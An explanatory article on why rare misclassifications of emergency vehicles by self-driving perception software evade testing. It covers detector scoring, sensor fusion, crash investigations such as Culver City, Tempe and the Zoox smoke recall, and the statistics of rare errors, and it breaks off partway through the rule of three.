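# Why rare misclassifications of emergency vehicles by driving software are hard to find in testing

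## How a car recognises a fire engine and how that is tested

Driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a car, either to help a human driver or to replace one. Its perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects on the road, each with a position and a label such as "car", "pedestrian" or "fire engine". This system relies on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts those settings automatically until the network's outputs largely match the labels people have given to a set of examples.

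Emergency vehicles (fire engines, ambulances and police vehicles, whether moving or parked at a scene) make up a small share of traffic but cause driving software persistent trouble. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said in July 2026 that self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Some of the errors responsible may be very rare. A network could label fire engines correctly thousands of times and then label one a bridge. If the error is rare enough, the software can pass every standard test and make it for the first time after release.

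How much the error matters depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 car controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car controls both, but the driver must stay engaged and ready to take over. At Level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions but must respond when the car asks. A Level 4 car drives itself within a defined domain, such as one city, and a Level 5 car would do so anywhere. At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the driver is supposed to notice if the software labels a fire engine "bridge", but at Levels 4 and 5 (driverless operation) there may be nobody at the wheel to do so.

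### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a fire engine stands across one lane of a motorway, 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 miles an hour. The car covers about 29 metres a second, so the software has about five seconds before the car reaches the fire engine.

A car detects a fire engine with up to three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, captures its shape in three dimensions. Radar measures its speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that safe driving at scale needs all three. Tesla's self-driving system, however, uses only cameras, as Fortune (2025) reported. In either design, the camera matters most for classifying the object, because lidar and radar are less suited to telling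 one class from another. Lidar data can show that something large and solid is in the lane without showing that it is a fire engine.

A neural network called a detector takes the camera image and outputs a box around each object, a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It picks the label from a short, fixed list, so it can label a fire engine "fire engine" only if that label is on the list. Mori, Brown and Peters found at most 23 classes in the public driving datasets for object detection (*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, 2023). Some companies add the finer label in a second step. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, describes a first stage that separates cars from trucks and a second network that marks some of them as emergency vehicles and passes this label to the prediction and planning software.

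The software then drops detections whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. If engineers set the threshold at 0.5, the software keeps a fire engine with a score of 0.91 and drops one with 0.42. The dropped fire engine is a missed detection, because it is on the road but not in the object list. In a misclassification, the object stays on the list under the wrong name. Changing the threshold does little about a fire engine that the detector labels "bridge" with a score of 0.91.

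A camera recording ten frames a second would capture about fifty before the car reached the fire engine. Tracking software links the boxes in successive frames into one object and combines their labels, so that a single bad frame does no harm. But a parked fire engine looks much the same from one frame to the next, so whatever confused the detector in the first frame may well confuse it in the thirtieth. Labels that keep changing cause a different problem. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies report, the braking was delayed because the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

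Driving systems differ in how they combine evidence from their sensors, a step called sensor fusion. NHTSA (2017), closing an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, described an automatic braking system that braked only when camera and radar agreed. The camera's classifier was trained on many images of the rear ends of vehicles, and complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification. A failure of the classifier was therefore enough to prevent automatic braking, even if the radar had detected the obstacle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current system, in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and uses all of it to detect objects. A second kind of evidence can correct camera errors. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* described camera software that mistook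 pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists, where a depth measurement would have shown a flat panel.

The planner, which runs last, predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and a speed. It should brake or change lanes for a stationary object the size of a fire engine in the car's lane. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Such a check helps with a mislabelled fire engine only if it uses the solid shape in the sensor data instead of relying on the label.

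This sequence is a simplification for some cars. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which a trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions without hand-written steps in between. Such a system can brake without first labelling the object ahead, so engineers could observe a failure to brake without finding the word "bridge" anywhere in the logs.

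### Why "bridge" is worse than "truck"

Cars need to drive under bridges without braking, so a planner may reasonably ignore an object labelled "bridge". If the object is really a fire engine, the car drives into it. If the detector had labelled the fire engine "truck" instead, the planner would still have treated it as a large obstacle in the lane, and the car would have stopped as it would for a correctly labelled fire engine.

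Mori and colleagues note that confusing a tree with a pole may have no consequences, while confusing a person with a pole may be critical. They also suggest that labelling a child as a dog may be worse than the reverse. Similarly, mistaking a bridge for a fire engine causes needless braking, which is a hazard for the car behind, but usually a lesser one than mistaking a fire engine for a bridge. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close to the car but benign if it is far away.

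Classifying a fire engine as a truck can be harmful. Mori and colleagues grouped objects into a hierarchy of labels according to what German traffic law requires a driver to do about them, and concluded that most errors between legal categories lead directly to a breach of the rules. A fire engine under way with its siren on has a right of way that an ordinary truck lacks. When a fire engine is parked across a lane, the planner mainly needs to register that it is there.

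The bridge example is an illustration, and no documented crash has exactly that cause. Cars have hit fire engines. The Star's *Spotting a fire truck ahead is easy for people* (2019) covers a Tesla on Autopilot that struck one on a Californian freeway in 2018, but its account doesn't mention a "bridge" label. The most similar case is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing its path. Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that Tesla was weighing two explanations. Either the camera and radar had failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the braking system had discounted the signal, as it was designed to do for structures such as bridges. CBS News' *AP Sources* gave a similar account, in which the system may have dismissed the signal as a false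 one from "an overpass or sign".

Those were theories, and they concerned a trailer. On an owners' forum, a contributor to the thread *Frmr AP Engineer on Brown Crash* quoted a former Autopilot engineer as saying that the car mistook the truck's underside for a bridge, but this is weak, second-hand evidence. NHTSA's closing report explains the crash differently, saying that the system was not designed to brake for crossing traffic and that the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in the camera's dataset.

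Still, the elements of the example have real precedents. In a September 2016 announcement, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, Tesla explained that a bridge over a dip in the road often looks like a collision course on radar. Fortune (2016) reported that the remedy was a "whitelist" of signs and bridges that the car could safely ignore. Adobe Research's *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* describes laboratory tests in which networks labelled vehicles in unusual poses as a bobsled, a punching bag and a parachute.

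### How engineers score a detector

Engineers divide their labelled images into at least two parts. The training set is the part from which the network learns. The held-out validation set is a part that training never touches, and the network's answers on it give an estimate of how it will do on new images. (Many teams keep a third part for a final check.)

A confusion matrix compares the true labels with the detector's output. The example below uses invented numbers for a validation set of 2,500 objects, 100 of which are fire engines. The last row counts boxes that the detector drew where there was no object.

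| True object | Output "fire engine" | Output "truck" | Output "bridge" | No output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 90 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Truck | 28 | 1,925 | 2 | 45 | 2,000 |
| Bridge | 0 | 4 | 390 | 6 | 400 |
| No object | 2 | 30 | 6 | – | – |

Recall is the share of real fire engines that the detector labels correctly, which here is 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of "fire engine" outputs that are correct. Of the 120 such outputs, 28 are trucks and 2 are boxes around nothing, so precision is 90/120, or 75 per cent. The two missed detections are in the "No output" column, and the single dangerous misclassification is the 1 under "bridge".

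Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Raising it usually increases precision, because it removes doubtful boxes, and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. The simplest way to compute it is to rank all "fire engine" outputs by confidence score, note the precision at each correct one, and average over all the real fire engines, counting zero for any the detector never found. For example, if there are four real fire engines and five outputs that are, from highest score to lowest, right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision at the three correct outputs is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth fire engine was not found and counts as zero, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Averaging this over all labels gives mean average precision, the usual main score for a detector. Mori and colleagues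 object that it ignores how severe each wrong label is, so the seven fire engines called "truck" and the one called "bridge" count the same.

### From recorded data to the public road

Testing starts with scoring the software on recorded data. This stage checks the software's labels most directly, because people have already marked what each object is. Developers can also replay a recorded drive through the full software. Waymo calls this open-loop simulation and considers it insufficient, because recorded traffic does not react to what the car does.

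In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to what the simulated car does. Waymo has run tens of billions of miles this way, including events too rare or too dangerous to stage. How well these miles test perception depends on what the simulator feeds to the software. Some simulators generate artificial camera and lidar data, as Waymo's can, and the detector must then identify the objects in it. A simulator can also give the planner a ready-made list of objects, which takes much less computation. The fire engine is then already correctly labelled, so no misclassification can occur, however many miles the simulator covers.

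Closed-track tests put real cars in staged situations. After the Florida crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes behind a lead vehicle that was stopped, moving or slowing down. The cars avoided a crash in most of these trials, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing or turning across its path. Track tests give firm results, but only for the small number of situations staged.

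Testing on public roads comes last, at first with a trained person ready to take over and later, for a driverless service, without one. Waymo maintains that nothing substitutes for miles without a human in the car, because human supervision and simulation can resolve situations that the software would otherwise have to handle itself. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has more of those miles than most of its rivals, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. If a safety driver brakes early for a fire engine, the test ends before it shows how the software would have responded. For driver assistance, the supervised stage never quite ends, because the customer remains the supervisor after the sale.

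### Two standards of reliability

The people who build neural networks and the people who certify aircraft controls mean very different things by a low error rate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent. The National Academies report gives 97.0 per cent as the best accuracy, citing a 2019 paper. For safety-critical systems, it gives a common baseline of 10⁻⁹, or one error in a billion. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich's explanation that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

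The two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million. This ratio can't be applied directly to cars, because the ImageNet figure counts errors per photograph, while safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation, and a car gets many frames of the same fire engine, often from several sensors. But a change of units would not close so large a gap, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it either. It proposes achieving the required reliability through the system around the network, for instance with radar and lidar that still work when camera recognition fails, or with a network that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty.

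How much extra sensors help depends on the rule that combines them. If camera and radar each fail to register the fire engine in 3 per cent of encounters with one, and the failures are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor registers it fails in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 per cent, of encounters. A car that requires both sensors to register it, as the 2016 Tesla did, fails in 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 per cent, which is worse than having one sensor. Even if any one sensor could trigger braking, the car would need six such sensors with independent failures to get below one failure in a billion encounters, and independence is doubtful, since smoke at a fire can obscure camera and lidar together. That rule also makes the car brake for every false alarm from any sensor. NHTSA found that the classification algorithms in both the Tesla and the Mercedes were designed to avoid braking for false alarms.

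## Wrong label, missed object or wrong response: what the crashes show

A car that drives into a parked fire engine may have failed in any of four ways. The detector may have given the fire engine the wrong label. It may have missed the fire engine, or found it too late to prevent the crash. A later rule may have blocked the response to a correct detection (a suppressed detection). Or the planner may have had correct information and still chosen a bad manoeuvre. The crash could look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Adding thousands of fire engines to the training set would not help a car whose cruise control ignores every stationary object at motorway speed.

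| Failure | What a complete log would contain | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | An object in the right place, called "bridge" | Training data, the list of labels, or a planner that relies less on labels |
| Missed or late detection | Nothing in the fire engine's place until the last moment | Sensors, detector, confidence threshold |
| Suppressed detection | The fire engine, correctly placed and labelled, and no request to brake | The rule, and how it trades missed hazards against false alarms |
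| Wrong manoeuvre | The fire engine, correctly placed and labelled, and a path that conflicts with it | Prediction and planning |

One crash can involve more than one of these failures. If the planner ignores a fire engine because the detector labelled it "bridge", the crash counts as a wrong label, because the label was the first output to be wrong. A detection that the software drops for its low confidence score counts as missed, not suppressed, because suppression happens to objects that the sensors and detector have already reported.

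### Culver City, January 2018

The documented crash most like the fire engine example happened on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, at about 8:40 on a Monday morning. Firefighters attending an earlier collision had left their engine diagonally across the leftmost southbound lane, with its emergency lights on. A 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the back of it at about 31 miles an hour, injuring no one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last 15 seconds before the impact from data that Tesla had downloaded from the car, and published the result as *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

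The Tesla was following an SUV or pickup truck at 21 miles an hour in heavy traffic. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved one lane to the right to get round the fire engine. With no vehicle to follow, Autopilot's cruise control accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 80 miles an hour. About 0.49 seconds before impact, the system detected a stationary object ahead and sounded a warning. Automatic emergency braking never activated, the driver neither braked nor steered, and the car hit the fire engine at 30.9 miles an hour.

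On these timings, late detection is the best-supported explanation. A car travelling at 21 miles an hour can stop in about 15 metres with gentle braking (3 metres per second squared). The Tesla covered about 35 metres in its last three seconds, so it had enough room to stop if it had detected the fire engine soon after the other vehicle moved away. At 0.49 seconds before the crash, it had less than 7 metres left. Even if it had braked hard immediately, it would still have hit the fire engine at 15 to 20 miles an hour.

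It is unclear why the detection came so late, because the investigators had no camera data. The classifier may have drawn no box around the fire engine, drawn one with a low score, or given it a wrong label for three seconds. It is also unclear what counted as a detection in this log. The radar may have received reflections from the fire engine much earlier, and the software may have discarded them.

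As in the system NHTSA had examined a year earlier, emergency braking needed radar and camera to agree, and unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire engine standing diagonally across a lane is arguably such a shape. The brakes would have stayed off whether the camera had labelled it "bridge" or reported nothing, because the two sensors would not have agreed in either case. The Culver City crash is therefore compatible with the bridge example but is not evidence for it.

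Engineers call the lead vehicle's departure a cut-out. Cut-outs are hard to handle because the stationary vehicle comes into view suddenly, leaving little time to assess it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, had tried cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of ten car models in 2018, but they were not yet part of its validated standard tests. Several models did badly in its tests with stationary vehicles. Tesla's owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after a cut-out, especially above 50 miles an hour. The Culver City car was travelling well below that speed.

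The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond, not a perception error, as the probable cause. It attributed this to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage from driving, and the driver's disregard of Tesla's guidance. The driver, who had been having coffee and a bagel, never saw the fire engine. Autopilot had been on for about 29 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time.

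### Why radar discounts stationary objects

A fire engine is a large metal object that reflects radar well, but radar alone could not trigger the brakes because so many other things beside a road reflect radar too.

Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. If a car is doing 65 miles an hour behind a truck doing 60, the gap closes at 5 miles an hour, and the truck stands out because almost nothing else in view closes at that rate. The gap to a parked fire engine closes at 65 miles an hour, but so does the gap to every sign, guard rail, manhole cover and bridge ahead, so closing speed doesn't distinguish the fire engine from them.

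Conventional car radar measures direction coarsely, and height worst of all, so it can struggle to separate a fire engine in the lane from a bridge above it. For a radar mounted half a metre above the road, the underside of a bridge with 5 metres of clearance is less than 2 degrees above horizontal at a distance of 150 metres. If the road dips before the bridge, the radar may point straight at it, an effect Tesla described in its 2016 announcement. The angle grows to about 5 degrees at 50 metres, but at 65 miles an hour the car is then less than two seconds away.

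Cars pass bridges and signs constantly but rarely meet a parked fire engine. A car that braked for every stationary radar reflection would brake needlessly far more often than for a real obstacle. Engineers have therefore commonly discounted stationary reflections unless a camera confirms the obstacle or the radar has previously tracked it in motion. Such a system can stop behind a car in a traffic jam because the radar tracked that car as it slowed to a halt. When the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked fire engine, the radar has no earlier record of the fire engine moving, so its reflection is still discounted unless the camera confirms it.

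The clearest published example of such a rule concerns Ford. Its BlueCruise system, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain roads, uses camera and radar together to detect and classify objects. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed the cruise control to "inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" when the car approaches them at 62 miles an hour or more. Ford's reason was the potential for false detections at long distances. (NHTSA does not mention bridges or signs.)

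The 62-mile threshold makes some engineering sense. Gentle braking from that speed takes nearly 130 metres, so the cruise control would have to react to a stationary vehicle at a range where false detections are a known problem. At lower speeds it can react when the vehicle is closer. But above the threshold, the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at the speeds where hitting one is most likely to kill.

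In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars, none of them emergency vehicles, and three people died. The NTSB reported on the crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both happened at night, with the Fords travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 miles an hour, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Each time, a vehicle ahead had swerved round the obstruction moments before, much as in Culver City.

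Both speeds were above Ford's threshold, so the cruise control was designed to ignore the stopped cars even if the sensors detected them, but that doesn't prove the rule caused the crashes. Ford's separate emergency braking function failed to slow either car, and NHTSA noted that poor lighting could also limit the system. The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. The sensors may have missed the stopped cars, the rule may have suppressed a correct detection, or both may have happened at different moments of the same approach.

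### NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot

The Culver City crash was one of several in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA opened an investigation into these crashes, PE21-020, in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) listed 11 crashes, with 17 injuries and one death. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to a fuller engineering analysis, EA22-002, removing one crash and adding six for a total of 16. A few of the 16 involved road-maintenance trucks instead of emergency vehicles.

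NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and that automatic emergency braking acted in about half. In those crashes, the software did eventually register an obstacle. In a car built like the one in Culver City, emergency braking also required confirmation from the camera, so the camera system must have classified the obstacle as a target by the time the brakes acted. Such a crash could fit a "bridge" label that lasted until the final second, but not one that lasted until impact.

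In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. A warning marks the moment when a collision looks imminent, and detection may come well before that, so the software did not necessarily detect the vehicles 7 seconds late. But if it did detect them earlier, the cruise control should have slowed the car and apparently did not, which would suggest that the software suppressed the detection or chose the wrong manoeuvre. The published summary does not give the detection times needed to distinguish between these explanations.

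By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

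The 211 frontal crashes include those at emergency scenes, though NHTSA did not publish how many. They killed 14 people. For 109 of them the agency had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
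| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, about the time available in the fire engine example. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not kept its drivers engaged, and that an attentive driver would have avoided many of the crashes or made them less severe.

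These times describe what a person could have seen, and they don't show when the software detected anything or what label it applied. About the software, the agency said only, in general terms, that crashes are often severe when a driver is disengaged and the car meets something beyond Autopilot's capabilities, "e.g., obstacle detection and/or forward path planning". That phrase is broad enough to cover all four failures.

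A regulator dealing with a Level 2 system has a good argument for stopping there. The driver is supposed to compensate for every kind of software failure, so a system that lets drivers stop watching is defective whichever kind occurs. Getting drivers to watch the road would have prevented many of these crashes, even if no one had identified a wrong label. However, the argument does not apply to a driverless car, and it does not explain why Autopilot failed to stop for vehicles in plain view. Tesla had evidently seen room for improvement in perception, since in October 2021 NHTSA asked the company about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. Later laboratory experiments with flashing lights have examined that difficulty.

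In December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about 2 million cars. The remedy strengthened Autopilot's warnings and controls on driver attention. Tesla did not claim that it changed how the cars recognised obstacles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, by January 2026.

It is less certain whether the update works. On the day NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to find out. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report on the query, and its conclusions would in any case concern drivers' attention.

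A newer investigation, which goes further into perception, covers crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable assistance system, in conditions that impaired the cameras' view. NHTSA (2026) found that FSD did not recognise the impairment or did not warn the driver in time. In the additional crashes that the agency identified from Tesla's responses, it wrote, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This official finding of missed detection concerns ordinary vehicles ahead, not emergency vehicles.

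### Tempe: labels that kept changing

Investigators know far more about Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018. Uber gave the NTSB its software's record of the objects it had detected, the labels it had applied and the path it had predicted for each object. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
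|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

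The software never applied the label "pedestrian", and Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A wrong label need not have been fatal, because the software had located an object and could have measured its movement across the road. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate where the pedestrian was heading from a single position, so it based its prediction on how objects with that label typically move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

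The software finally determined that the object was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. To stop from 43 miles an hour at the system's maximum braking (7 metres per second squared), the car needed at least 27 metres, and it had about 22. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression. The software held off braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the software to slow the car gradually and sound an alert in that case instead of braking fully. The operator, who had spent most of the last six seconds looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

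The Tempe crash therefore combines two of the four failures. The wrong labels came first, and the suppression rule then used up most of the little time left. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only make a crash less severe. These changes make a wrong label less dangerous, though they don't make the labels more accurate.

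Uber's software would have handled a parked fire engine differently, because there would have been no past movement to discard and "stationary" would have been the right prediction. The software also treated an object labelled "other" as a possible obstacle if it was directly in the car's path. The available labels for detected objects were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other, so this part of the software could not have labelled the fire engine a bridge. The danger of a wrong label depends on which labels exist and what the planner does with each, and both vary between companies' software.

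### San Francisco and the smoke-filled road

On the night of 17 August 2023, a fire engine collided with a driverless Cruise taxi at an intersection in San Francisco. An ambulance took away the taxi's only passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. The fire engine had its lights and siren on, according to the police statement in Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). One possible explanation is that the taxi failed to recognise the fire engine.

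Cruise gave a different explanation the next day in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023). The company wrote that the car had identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it could be distinguished from background noise. Buildings hid the cross street until vehicles were very close to the intersection, and the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The taxi detected the risk of a collision and braked, but not in time.

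If this account is right, the software labelled the fire engine correctly but had trouble predicting its path and responding to it. The software may even have made no serious mistake, if the buildings left too little time for any driver to react. But the account is preliminary, comes from a company under pressure from regulators, and contains no timings, so late detection remains possible. "Almost immediately" could mean a tenth of a second or a whole second, and at an intersection this difference may decide whether there is a crash. Even a poor siren detector would pick out a siren as soon as it could distinguish it, but it would do so later than a good one. Cruise added that its cars had had more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, but did not say how many of them had gone wrong.

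The most recent case is hard to classify as only a wrong label, a missed object or a wrong response. On 20 June 2026 an empty driverless taxi operated by Amazon's Zoox came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Nobody had yet cordoned off the road. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. In July, a week after NHTSA's warning about interference with first responders, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its taxis on public roads, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

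The recall report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly in active emergency scenes". That wording does not separate a perception failure from a planning failure. Zoox left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, although the same document mentions a root-cause investigation lasting about two weeks. The report does not mention whether the software had detected any fire engine.

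Smoke is hard for a detector to handle because it has no fixed outline and can hide other objects. A car can drive through smoke, but whether it should depends on the source, and at a fire there are people and vehicles in the road. A car could therefore enter a scene it should have avoided even if its detector labeled every visible vehicle correctly. Zoox seems to have treated the problem as one of recognizing the scene. The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026) reported that the company described the update as an improvement to an existing ability to detect active emergency scenes.

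### What the public records can establish

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to the tenth of a second because Uber had recorded its software's labels and handed them over. Investigators don't usually get such records and often have to rely on a car's event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and steering. The recorder can show that a car did not brake, but not whether the software mislabeled an object, missed it or suppressed the detection.

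US federal law does not require carmakers to record data from partly automated driving. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB concluded that without such a requirement, critical information about crashes involving partly automated driving "remains inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers. The amount of evidence therefore depends largely on what each company chose to record, and sometimes on whether the hardware survived.

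Even the number of crashes is uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla generally received automatic crash data only if an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. A car also needs a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the data. The agency found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

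Near misses are even harder to count. If a car labels a fire engine "bridge" and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate, and the driver cannot know what the label was. In the BlueCruise case, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents across Ford's vehicles. Many of these reports described cruise control that failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, but the owners could not say why it failed.

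Outsiders can therefore often establish the speed and timing of a crash and whether the car braked. Occasionally, as with Ford, they can also establish that the software has a rule for suppressing detections. But they can seldom establish how the software labeled the struck vehicle. NHTSA's published analyses of the Autopilot crashes do not give the label for any struck vehicle, and the camera data that might have contained one for the Culver City crash were unavailable. The lack of any documented crash caused by a "bridge" label is thus only weak evidence that no such crash has happened. Better evidence would have to come from the companies, which could search whatever logs they keep for mislabeled emergency vehicles, including in encounters that ended safely.

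## What "rare" means and how many encounters a test needs

Outsiders can seldom find out how a car's software classified a fire engine, so the developer has to measure before release how often the software makes mistakes. The amount of driving this takes depends on whether encounters with fire engines are rare, mistakes during those encounters are rare, or both.

"Rare" can mean three things. Fire engines may be rare on the road, as measured by the exposure rate, which is the number of encounters per mile. An encounter is one occasion on which the car meets an emergency vehicle, however many camera frames it lasts. Fire engines may also be rare in the training data, so the detector has few examples to learn from. Or the failure itself may be rare, meaning that the software labels almost every fire engine correctly. The per-encounter error rate is the share of encounters in which the software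 misclassifies the vehicle.

Encounters with emergency vehicles, training examples of them, and misclassifications of them can each be rare without the others being rare. A taxi fleet in a large city may pass ambulances all day, have thousands of recordings of them, and still mislabel one in every few thousand. A developer can also fill a training set with fire engines that its cars hardly ever encounter.

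The harm that an error does depends on three factors:

harm per mile = exposure rate × per-encounter error rate × probability of harm given an error

Scarce training data affects this formula only through the error rate, which it tends to raise. The last factor depends on which wrong label the software assigns and how the car responds, and is much higher for "bridge" than for "truck".

Developers can reduce exposure to emergency scenes, errors, or the harm from an error. Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023) lists email alerts from San Francisco's emergency services about scenes to avoid, which reduce exposure, and better recognition of emergency scenes, which should reduce errors. A planner that stops for any solid object in its lane, however the software labels it, reduces the harm from an error.

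### Ten million miles without an error

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a fire engine once per 100,000 miles and the software mislabels one in every 1,000 it meets. A test of 10 million miles would then yield 100 encounters. The chance that the software labels all 100 correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent, so the test has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the error.

After release, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week has 50 encounters a week and makes the error about once every 20 weeks. This mileage is realistic, since Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week.

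If one error in ten injures somebody, the formula gives 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one injury crash per billion miles. The fleet would drive for nearly four years, on average, between such crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its driverless cars, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The fire engine error would add 0.001 to the 0.67. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still have this flaw, and nobody could find it from the overall crash rate.

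### The rule of three

Suppose instead that the developer does not know the error rate, and that a test produces *n* encounters and no errors. If the true rate is *p* and the encounters are independent (an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely), the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

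(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

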